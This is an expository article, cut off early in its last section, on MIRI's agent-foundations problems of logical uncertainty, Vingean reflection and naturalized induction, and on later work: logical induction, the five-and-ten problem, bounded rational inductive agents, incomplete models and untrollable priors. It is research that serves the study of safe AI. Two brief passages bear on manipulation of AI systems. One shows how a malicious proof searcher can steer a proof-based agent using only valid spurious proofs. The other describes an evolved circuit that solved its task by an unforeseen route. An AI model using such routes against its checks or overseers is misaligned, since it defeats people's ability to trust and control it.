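# Logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction after logical induction

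## The three problems as MIRI listed them in 2014

Logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction are open problems in the mathematics of reasoning. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet worked out, such as whether an unproved theorem is true. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose particular actions one cannot predict because it is smarter than oneself. Naturalized induction is learning about a world that one is part of.

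The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, listed all three problems together in 2014. MIRI's mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human machine intelligence has a positive impact, and the list was an attempt to find mathematics that people could usefully do before any such machine existed. The resulting research, on the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents, is called agent foundations. In 2016 MIRI researchers published the logical induction criterion, a partial answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, and in 2018 they restated much of the list under the name "embedded agency".

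### The agenda and its criteria

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) published the list as MIRI's technical report 2014–8, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They divided the work of making a very intelligent system safe into building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and giving it good goals. Logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction all fall under reliability, along with decision theory.

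Soares and Fallenstein thought reliability would need new mathematics as well as testing, because a clever search process finds solutions its testers never imagined. In their example, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They argued that trusting a system outside the laboratory requires knowing exactly what problem it solves and why it solves it. The problem can be specified before the system exists, though the explanation of why the system solves it has to wait.

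Soares and Fallenstein drew an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, since no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer can run that search, but anyone who understands it knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent ideal for general reasoning. They granted that in many fields the application came before the theory, so their argument depends on the stakes. They wanted the theory first where a mistake could be catastrophic.

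A problem had to meet four criteria to get onto the list.

- **Tractable.** It had to contain concrete open questions on which someone could make progress immediately.
- **Uncrowded.** Program verification stayed off the list, crucial as it is, because plenty of people already worked on it.
- **Focused.** It had to help with building aligned systems in particular, over and above intelligent systems in general.
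- **Unsafe to delegate to machines.** An AI with poor eyesight can still do good research on computer vision, and has every incentive to. It is much riskier to ask an AI to find better ways of revising its confidence in claims when nobody understands probability well enough to say what "better" means.

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an earlier version of the same report, answers the objection that people could avoid the last criterion by building a system whose decisions are good enough, confining it to areas where they trust it, and letting it work out the rest. It argues that even this indirect approach needs more theory than anyone had, because someone must understand the obstacles well enough to justify confidence that the system is doing the job correctly.

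The problems were certainly uncrowded, but it is doubtful that they met the focus criterion. Soares and Fallenstein noted that some readers found decision theory and logical uncertainty more like generic AI theory than safety research. They conceded that progress might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, but replied that it would help much more with aligned ones, because a designer who lacks the theory can still build something powerful by trial and error but has only intuition for judging whether it is safe. This argument about what designers will need is plausible, but no theorem supports it.

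Soares and Fallenstein called the problems "tractable" because they expected progress on them in the near future. They thought it "less clear whether they can be fully solved", so a problem could meet their criterion and never be fully solved.

### Logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem of logical uncertainty with a black box. A ball goes in through one chute and can come out of either of two others, and inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate contraption. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box doesn't know where the ball will emerge, and probability theory handles that kind of ignorance well. Now suppose she has the full blueprint and understands every lever. She may still have no idea where the ball will emerge, because the machine is too complicated to trace through in the time she has.

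Standard probability theory cannot describe her situation because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Ordinary Bayesian updating relies on this assumption. To revise a hypothesis in the light of evidence, one needs the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and so one must already know what the hypothesis implies. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a purer example. One half seems the sensible probability that the googolth digit of pi is odd, yet the definition of pi already fixes the answer.

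The usual way to study this is to attach probabilities to sentences of formal logic. That covers a lot of ground, since a sentence of arithmetic can encode the claim that the ball leaves by the top chute. Write P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ. The assignment is coherent, relative to some set of axioms, when it obeys these rules:

- P(φ) = 1 for every φ that the axioms prove.
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ are equivalent.
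- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for every φ and ψ.

It follows that if φ implies ψ, then P(φ) can be no larger than P(ψ). Coherence can also be described in terms of complete and consistent theories, an approach that goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964. Each such theory labels every sentence true or false without contradicting itself. A coherent assignment is equivalent to a probability distribution over these theories, where P(φ) is the total probability of the theories that label φ true.

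However, coherence reintroduces logical omniscience, because it requires every theorem to have probability 1, no matter how long its shortest proof is. Only undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute, can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Whether the googolth digit of pi is odd is decidable, so a coherent reasoner with ordinary arithmetic among its axioms must already give "odd" a probability of 0 or 1. Coherent probabilities describe what a reasoner would believe after unlimited thought, but the practical question is what it should believe before then.

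Soares and Fallenstein split that question in two. One half, which they called "Impossible Possibilities", is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a distribution over complete theories. The woman with the blueprint has to take seriously both a world where the ball comes out at the top and a world where it comes out at the bottom, even though one of these is logically impossible. They suggested counting any assignment of true and false as possible if it looks consistent so far, and discarding it as soon as a contradiction turns up.

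The other half, "Logical Priors", concerns the starting weights. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is incomplete, so there are many ways to extend it to a complete theory, and a prior has to spread probability over them. A computer must also be able to approach that prior by successive approximations. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a prior with attractive properties in 2013, but in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable process can approximate it. Demski and Paul Christiano had each proposed other priors, neither of which Soares and Fallenstein thought fully satisfactory. They added that it was not yet clear which properties a logical prior should have, or which ones it could have.

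### Vingean reflection

Anyone who could predict everything a smarter agent would do would already be as smart as that agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. It matters for AI if, as Soares and Fallenstein thought likely, people first build a moderately intelligent system that then builds, or turns itself into, a superintelligence. The outcome would then depend on whether the first system judged its successor correctly.

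Checking a successor agent is a different kind of problem from checking ordinary software. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial military general. Existing verification methods could confirm that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general has to run a whole war, and it is useful because it will think of things its builders did not. A parent agent can't work out what its successor would do in each situation, as the textbook method of backwards induction requires, because if it could, the successor would add nothing.

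People do manage this sort of trust in small cases. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which justified their belief that it was trying to win and was good at it. The agenda's technical problem is to find the general method behind such beliefs, so that agents can reason reliably about smarter agents without violating the Vingean principle.

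In MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer paper on the subject, Fallenstein and Soares explained that they turned to formal logic because expected utility maximisation, the standard model of a rational agent, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. Proofs fit the principle better. For example, a proof that a sorting program always returns a sorted list covers inputs that nobody has tried. Similarly, an agent might prove that all its successor's actions will be acceptable without knowing what they are. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real machines would act on proofs alone, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

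Logic also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Ideally, the agent would argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that its successor's reasoning is therefore sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks the second step. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound either, and a system that permits this kind of argument is inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein listed this separately as the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, a related result on what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The problem is how agents can gain very high confidence in agents that reason in similar ways while avoiding paradoxes of self-reference.

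A practical machine would reason with probabilities, but replacing certainties with probabilities doesn't by itself remove these obstacles of formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2014 result by Fallenstein showing that many of them carry over to early probabilistic logics. The result doesn't prove that every probabilistic reasoner must face them.

### Naturalized induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published what is now called Solomonoff induction, a good theory of prediction for a reasoner that stands outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents it as the model that a theory of naturalized induction should match.

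The environment sends the agent one bit at a time, and the agent predicts each bit before it arrives. A hypothesis is any computer program that prints a string of bits. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. After each bit, the agent deletes every program whose output disagrees with what it has seen. The probability it gives to a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next. Suppose only two programs survive, one of 3 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 5 bits that prints a 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent gives probability 4/5 to a 1.

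No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever print another bit. If the agent could, its predictions would converge to the true probabilities, as long as some computable probability distribution generates the bits.

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, adds action. In each turn the agent now sends an action to the environment and receives an observation with a numerical reward attached. The hypotheses are programs that take the agent's past actions as input and return the next observation and reward, with the same weights as before. AIXI looks ahead a fixed number of turns and compares policies, a policy being a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The value of a policy π is

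V(π) = Σ w(M) · R(M, π),

where the sum runs over all programs M that fit the history so far, w(M) is the weight of M, and R(M, π) is the total reward that π would collect from M within the horizon. AIXI takes the first action of the best policy, then repeats the calculation with the new observation. Shane Legg and Hutter used a similar weighted sum of rewards as a general measure of intelligence.

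Both constructions separate the agent from its environment, except for a channel for observations and, in AIXI's case, another for actions. Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of essays on the problem, called such reasoners Cartesian, after Descartes' division between mind and body. Real agents are made of the same matter as their environment, and their reasoning is a physical process within it.

Soares argued that restricting Solomonoff induction to limited programs does not help. An inductor that considers only programs below some length that run for at most t steps per turn must run those programs to use them as hypotheses, which takes more than t steps per turn. The world that contains the inductor therefore also takes more than t steps per turn, so it is not among the hypotheses, and the inductor gives zero probability to its own existence. The unlimited version has the same problem because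 it is uncomputable, so no computable world can contain it.

His other example, the Heating Up game, concerns action. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or do an enormous computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent runs too hot. Whether the agent should try to crack the box depends on how much heat it gives off while thinking. AIXI cannot represent this, because in its framework the agent affects the world only through the action it picks.

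Soares and Fallenstein asked four questions about naturalized induction. What is the formal induction problem for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it? Which environments embed a given agent? What is a simplicity prior over those environments? How is the agent scored? Solomonoff's theory answers the corresponding questions for an agent outside the world. Every program counts as an environment, shorter programs get more weight, and the agent is scored on how well it predicts the next bit.

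None of these answers works when the agent is part of its environment. Most programs do not contain the agent, and nobody had a good definition of what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm. The set of environments also has to include the real one, and Soares warned against assuming that present-day physics is correct, since the world looked Newtonian to scientists of an earlier century. It is also unclear whether an agent should get credit for building itself a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. Even what the agent has learned is hard to define when the environment can alter its memory.

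### How the problems depend on one another

Logical uncertainty is central to the list. An agent inside a world is smaller than that world and can't compute it, so it must hold beliefs about a computation it will never finish. This is the same situation as the black box, with the universe as the machine. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a theory of logical uncertainty seemed necessary even to formalise naturalized induction. Soares thought Solomonoff's method might be adaptable once such a theory existed.

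Logical uncertainty matters for Vingean reflection because a parent agent may know its successor's source code line by line and still not know what the successor will do. An error here could also do more harm than an error anywhere else, so trust in successors is a severe test of any theory of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that an agent with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would handle its successors well without further help. They still wanted to study the case directly because of its importance and because they hoped it would show what logically uncertain reasoning has to be like. Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* described the work on proofs as a substitute for the missing theory.

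If they were right about this, a strong theory of logical uncertainty should make the other problems easier. It could not solve them completely, because a method for assigning probabilities to unfinished computations does not determine which worlds contain a given algorithm.

### A checklist for later results

Soares and Fallenstein posed questions without stating criteria for answering them. Their usual term for an adequate solution was "satisfactory", which leaves much to judgment. Still, their questions and the failures they described imply fairly definite requirements.

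| Problem | Question | What a result has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty: impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate coherent probabilities? | A procedure that a computer can run, with sensible probabilities before any proof arrives and progress toward coherence as deduction continues |
| Logical uncertainty: logical priors | What should the starting probabilities be? | A prior that a limited reasoner can approximate, with reasons to prefer it to its rivals |
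| Vingean reflection: smarter agents | How can an agent trust a smarter one? | Grounds for trust that do not require predicting the smarter agent's actions |
| Vingean reflection: the Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust one that reasons as it does? | Very high confidence in a similar reasoner, without inconsistency |
| Naturalized induction: the problem itself | What is the induction problem for an agent inside its world? | A definition as complete as Solomonoff's |
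| Naturalized induction: environments | Which worlds embed the agent? | A test for whether a world contains a given algorithm, and a set of worlds broad enough to include the real one |
| Naturalized induction: simplicity | What is a simplicity prior over those worlds? | Weights that favour simple worlds and do not rule out the agent's own existence |
| Naturalized induction: scoring | How is the agent scored? | A measure of success that still makes sense when the world can change the agent |

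The problems differ in how much a solution's practicality matters. Logical uncertainty is about reasoning with limited computing power, so a method that only an infinite computer could run would not address it. Soares expected any solution to naturalized induction to be impractical and almost certainly uncomputable, as Solomonoff's theory of induction was, but he wanted one anyway for the concepts it would provide.

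## From beliefs to decisions: bounded inductive agents

The criterion that MIRI researchers published in 2016 defines a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them day by day as it computes more. No efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit it, meaning that none can make unlimited profits from its probabilities while risking only a limited amount. This is a theory of what to believe. It can't be turned into a theory of what to do just by having an agent use the inductor to estimate how well each available action would turn out and then take the best one. The agent will take only one of the actions, and if it can reason about its own program, it may know which. To evaluate the others, it then has to work out what would follow from actions it knows it won't take.

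### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a choice that should be trivial. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on it. The probability of an outcome given an action is P(outcome and action) / P(action). If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this ratio is 0/0, so the conditional probability is undefined.

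An agent that relies on proofs does get an answer, but it can be the wrong one. Suppose the agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The agent receives whichever bill it takes, so it seems that no such proof could exist.

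But one does exist, because of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
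3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10. The second half of P is therefore an "if" with a false condition, which in classical logic is true whatever comes after it.
5. So P is true.

The agent's own formal system can carry out this argument, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, and a longer search would not help, because it would only make the agent more certain to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious.

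*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from elsewhere and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) A malicious proof searcher can control such an agent using only valid proofs. The essay credits Benja Fallenstein, co-author of the 2014 agenda, with noticing the problem. Not every agent that uses proofs is vulnerable. According to a note by MIRI, a design by Vladimir Slepnev has the five-and-ten problem, but a similar one by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff does not.

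Changing the order of the search helps only in easy cases. An agent that looks for short proofs first will take the $10 here, since there is a very short proof of what each bill is worth. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the shortest proof is a spurious one.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its own action makes the conditional probability well defined but not necessarily sensible. A real agent might never be certain of its action, if only because its hardware could fail. Their example is an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, and if it turns left for that reason, its reasoning has gone wrong.

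Logical inductors have the same weakness, which Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out. An inductor's probabilities are prices in a simulated market, where the betting strategies act as traders and can make conditional bets. A trader can bet, for example, that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10, with the bet void if the agent takes the $5. Suppose a trader that starts with most of the money bets this way. The agent then expects little from the $10 and takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Because no trader has exploited the market, the inductor still meets its criterion even if the agent takes the $5 forever.

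The standard repair is to make the agent explore by taking every action with some small probability, at times it can't predict, so that it sees what the $10 is really worth. But an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably than when it takes it as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer could not foresee it and might not think it worth punishing, but an agent that learned from this to steal routinely would not get the job.

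Another proposal, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, has the agent ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance. According to a reply, this works for the five-and-ten problem but is basically causal decision theory, which evaluates an action as an intervention from outside. The proposal might therefore fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

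Demski and Garrabrant think the example matters because it is so simple, though they don't expect intelligent machines to pass up $10 bills. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, yet there is still no good formal account of how it should compare the two. An outside observer can easily compare them by plugging different agents into the problem and seeing how each does, but an agent inside the problem cannot do that.

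### Judging only the actions taken

In the setting Oesterheld and colleagues use, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. It picks one option from each set and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards for the other options are undefined, which avoids the question of what an untaken action would have brought.

They motivate this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which one option pays 1/2 for certain and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise. Consider a deterministic agent that knows every logical fact and always picks the better option. If it is going to take the certain option, the other one is worth 1, so it should switch. But if it is going to take the other one, that option is worth 0, so it should take the certain 1/2 instead. No such agent can exist, so a theory that defines rationality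 by the true value of every option cannot recommend a choice here.

Their replacement is the boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. In each round t, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate e(t) of the reward r(t) it will get. It also considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward p(t) for taking it. A BRIA has to satisfy two conditions.

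**No overestimation** requires that the average of e(t) − r(t) over the first T rounds be at most 0 in the limit as T grows.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in any round t where the reward it promises, p(t), is greater than the agent's own estimate, e(t). To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of r(t) − p(t) over the rounds in which the agent tests it, where r(t) is the reward the agent receives. **Coverage** requires that every hypothesis in the class either outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds or has a record that falls to minus infinity along the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

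Roughly, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the tests keep yielding less reward than predicted. The agent needn't test hypotheses that predict little reward.

Each condition is weak on its own. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, but then almost any hypothesis would outpromise it, and it would need bad test results for all of them. If it always estimated 1, no hypothesis could outpromise it, but it would overestimate unless it earned 1. To satisfy both conditions, an agent must earn about as much as the best hypotheses that deliver the rewards they promise.

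### An auction that meets the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 0.

- Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller.
- The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
- The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
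- Every hypothesis then receives a small allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i might get 1/(n·i²).

Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance over all rounds, and the average allowance per round, summed over all hypotheses, must shrink to zero.

The proof mostly consists of tracking the hypotheses' wealth. Hypotheses gain wealth only from allowances and rewards, spend it only on winning bids, and never go into debt. So the winning bids, which are the agent's estimates, can exceed the rewards by no more than the total allowance, and the average overestimate goes to zero. For coverage, suppose that a hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often. In each of those rounds, its wealth must have been smaller than its promise, since otherwise it would have bid the full promise and the agent's estimate would have been at least that high. Its allowance adds up to infinity,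 so its wealth can only have stayed this low if it lost an unlimited amount in tests.

An example with two hypotheses shows how the auction works. The accurate hypothesis recommends an option whose reward is always 0.6, and it promises 0.6. The inflated hypothesis recommends an option whose reward is always 0.2, but it promises 0.9. With only two hypotheses, giving each an allowance of 1/n in round n meets both requirements. The wealth columns show what each hypothesis has at the start of the round, and the inflated hypothesis wins the tie in round 1.

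| Round | Wealth, accurate | Wealth, inflated | Bid, accurate | Bid, inflated | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | inflated | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | inflated | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | inflated | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.83 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | inflated | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | accurate | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | inflated | 0.2 |
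| 7 | 2.45 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.37 | accurate | 0.6 |

By round 5 the inflated hypothesis can no longer afford to outbid its rival, so it has to save up its shrinking allowance before each win. Its next wins come in rounds 9, 14, 21 and 32, with each gap about 1.5 times as long as the last. The agent tests it 11 times in the first 100 rounds and 17 times in the first 1,000. The average reward is 0.556 after 100 rounds and 0.593 after 1,000, and it approaches 0.6 because the tests, though they never stop, become increasingly rare.

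Finding the best option among infinitely many hypotheses takes only slightly more computing power than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)·q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. The extra factor is necessary except in trivial cases. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. It would repeatedly outpromise the agent without ever being tested. A BRIA is therefore slightly too slow to belong to the class of hypotheses it considers, much as Soares's limited inductor was too slow to model the world that contained it.

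### What the agent earns

Suppose that in every round some option guarantees a reward of at least L(t), and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate L(t). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of L(t) in the limit. A hypothesis can recommend this option and promise L(t). Its recommendation always yields at least that much, so its record can't fall to minus infinity, and it can therefore promise more than the agent's estimate only finitely often. This means the agent's estimates are at least L(t) in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the limit, its average reward must also be at least the average of L(t).

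It follows that a BRIA learns to take the certain 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The same theorem solves the five-and-ten problem when the agent faces it repeatedly. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as 0.5, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 is always right, so the agent must take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the logical inductor's market, a rich trader could block the $10 by betting that it was worthless. In the BRIA's auction, a hypothesis can only promise that its own recommendation will do well, so it cannot bet against an action that nobody takes.

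A similar guarantee covers options whose payoffs are predictable in principle but not in practice. Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0, or take a known sum x(t). One hypothesis recommends the known sum and promises x(t), which the agent always receives. Another recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent's tests pick out no pattern in the digits, the bet pays more on average than this hypothesis promises. The agent's estimates must therefore rise to at least the larger of x(t) and 1/2, and the agent can earn that much only by betting on the digit when x(t) is below 1/2 and taking the sum when it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues extend this result to any payoffs whose average stays the same no matter which rounds a computationally limited program selects.

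The proofs need these promises because a policy's past earnings can be misleading. Suppose the agent follows whichever policy has earned the most so far, but has tried "take the largest number on offer" mostly in rounds where all the numbers are small, and a worse policy mostly in rounds where they are large. Then the worse policy will look better. An agent could avoid this bias by choosing at random when to test each policy, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want their theory to depend on randomness that the environment can't predict. Instead they compare the reward from each test with what the hypothesis promised for that round.

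They also reject regret minimisation, the usual standard in the mathematics of repeated choice. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. In one example, the options' values depend on the agent's own tendencies. If the agent picks option A with probability p, A is worth 1/4 + p/2 and B is worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A receives 3/4 and has regret 1/4, because B would have given 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret but receives only 1/4, the lowest possible reward. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, whose right answer philosophers dispute. A BRIA generally agrees with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what tends to accompany it, because the only evidence a BRIA uses is what happened when it acted.

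### Two agents in a game

Each player in a game is part of the other's environment, so games raise the same problem of self-reference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, meaning that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to something arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, a BRIA earns at least its maximin payoff in the limit, provided its hypotheses include the simplest constant ones.

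Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3, mutual defection gives each 1/3, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. The maximin payoff is 1/3, from defecting. Following the construction in the proof, let two agents always estimate 1/2, cooperate in 90% of rounds, and use the rest to test hypotheses. Whenever one agent tests a hypothesis, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 0.9 then earns only 1/3 per test, so its record falls without limit. Both agents meet the criterion, and each earns at least 0.6 on average.

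This result is striking because each agent cares only about its reward in the current round and so has no interest in building a reputation. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that two standard learning methods, fictitious play and regret minimisation, always end in defection in this game. But the theorem shows only that cooperating BRIAs exist. The proof constructs the two agents as a pair, using shared randomness to determine when each punishes the other's tests. It gives no reason to expect that two agents built separately would cooperate. The criterion also allows so many outcomes that it predicts little about any particular game. The paper lists as an open question whether play settles into the standard equilibria of game theory.

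### What the theory keeps from logical induction

Oesterheld and colleagues took several ideas for their theory of BRIAs from logical induction. Both theories define rationality relative to a class of efficient programs, and both use a market in which programs gain or lose influence according to how well they do. Both also produce a reasoner that is computable but needs more computing power than the programs it considers. A BRIA can need very little extra, whereas the known algorithm for logical induction is far slower than the traders it simulates and much too slow to use in practice.

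Unlike logical induction, the theory of bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) includes no account of beliefs about logic. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, and these probabilities become coherent in the limit, whereas a BRIA's only estimate each round is of its own next reward. It is also an open question whether a modified criterion could restore coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor by adding pseudorandom exploration, but they have not proved it.

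The theory also covers only one decision at a time. A BRIA can meet the criterion while making choices that leave it with only bad options later. This is a serious gap for applying the theory to a capable machine, because the agent tests optimistic hypotheses by acting on them, and some actions are irreversible. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a different auction, in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions, might allow planning across rounds.

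All the reward guarantees hold only in the limit, as they do for logical inductors. The auction gives one useful bound at finite times, because total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), this limits average overestimation to about 0.012 per round after 1,000 rounds. But there is no comparable bound on how long a good hypothesis waits for its first test. Under the same rule, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need more than 10²¹ rounds to accumulate a wealth of 0.5 from its allowance. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but loosen the bound on overestimation. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing on an arbitrary problem, so some reliance on long-run guarantees is unavoidable. They leave open whether their theory can help anyone build better systems.

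### Other descendants: incomplete models and untrollable priors

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) also applies the market idea to ordinary prediction, where the forecaster's world may be more complicated than any hypothesis it can hold. Suppose the bits of a sequence come in pairs. The first bit of each pair follows no pattern that the forecaster could learn, and the second always copies the first. A Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses each describe the whole sequence may have no correct hypothesis, but Kosoy's forecaster can use an incomplete model, which specifies only that the second bit copies the first. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, and it is correct if the true distribution is in the set.

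Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every correct model on the list. This holds even if an adversary picks the rest of the sequence after seeing the forecasts. The method assigns gamblers to each model whose bets are sure to make money if the model is correct and the forecasts violate it. The forecaster then sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group can't profit, which forces the forecasts toward the model. This partly addresses the problem of a reasoner smaller than its world, but convergence again comes only in the limit, and the paper has no analysis of computing time. Kosoy later built on incomplete models in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making.

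Other work went back to logical beliefs and tried to make them properly Bayesian. If a computable Bayesian reasoner updates on proved theorems one at a time, someone who chooses their order can push its probability for another sentence up and down forever. Abram Demski called such a reasoner "trollable". In *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) he presented a prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that doesn't have this flaw.

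Eisenstat's prior treats mathematics as a sequence of announcements. It draws sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence positive probability, and it throws out any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it updates on that sentence having been announced next. While a sentence φ is undecided, either φ or its negation could be the next announcement, so the probability of φ stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ). If μ(φ) and μ(not φ) are both 0.01, no choice of theorems can push the probability outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before φ is decided. If the announcements eventually include every theorem, the probabilities converge to the same coherent distribution regardless of the order of the announcements.

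A computer can approximate this prior to any accuracy, so it is an advance on the "Logical Priors" question from 2014. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, written soon afterwards, called it a fundamental advance and looked for a version that samples programs that print lists of sentences, rather than the sentences themselves. Such programs had let an earlier prior give positive probability to some infinite lists of sentences. Demski's own account, *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, still called logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty, even though a logical inductor's beliefs are not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution.

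## Estimating without proof: heuristic estimators at the Alignment Research Center

Mathematicians often confidently estimate quantities they can't calculate, using reasons that fall short of proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests, has been trying to turn this practice into an exact procedure. ARC asks what a reasoner with limited computing power should expect a fixed computation to output, which is close to MIRI's problem of logical uncertainty. Paul Christiano, who worked on this question at ARC, had earlier proposed one of the logical priors that Soares and Fallenstein discussed in 2014.

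### Heuristic arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes its main example from number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but it is easy to estimate how many lie below a bound N, such as one million.

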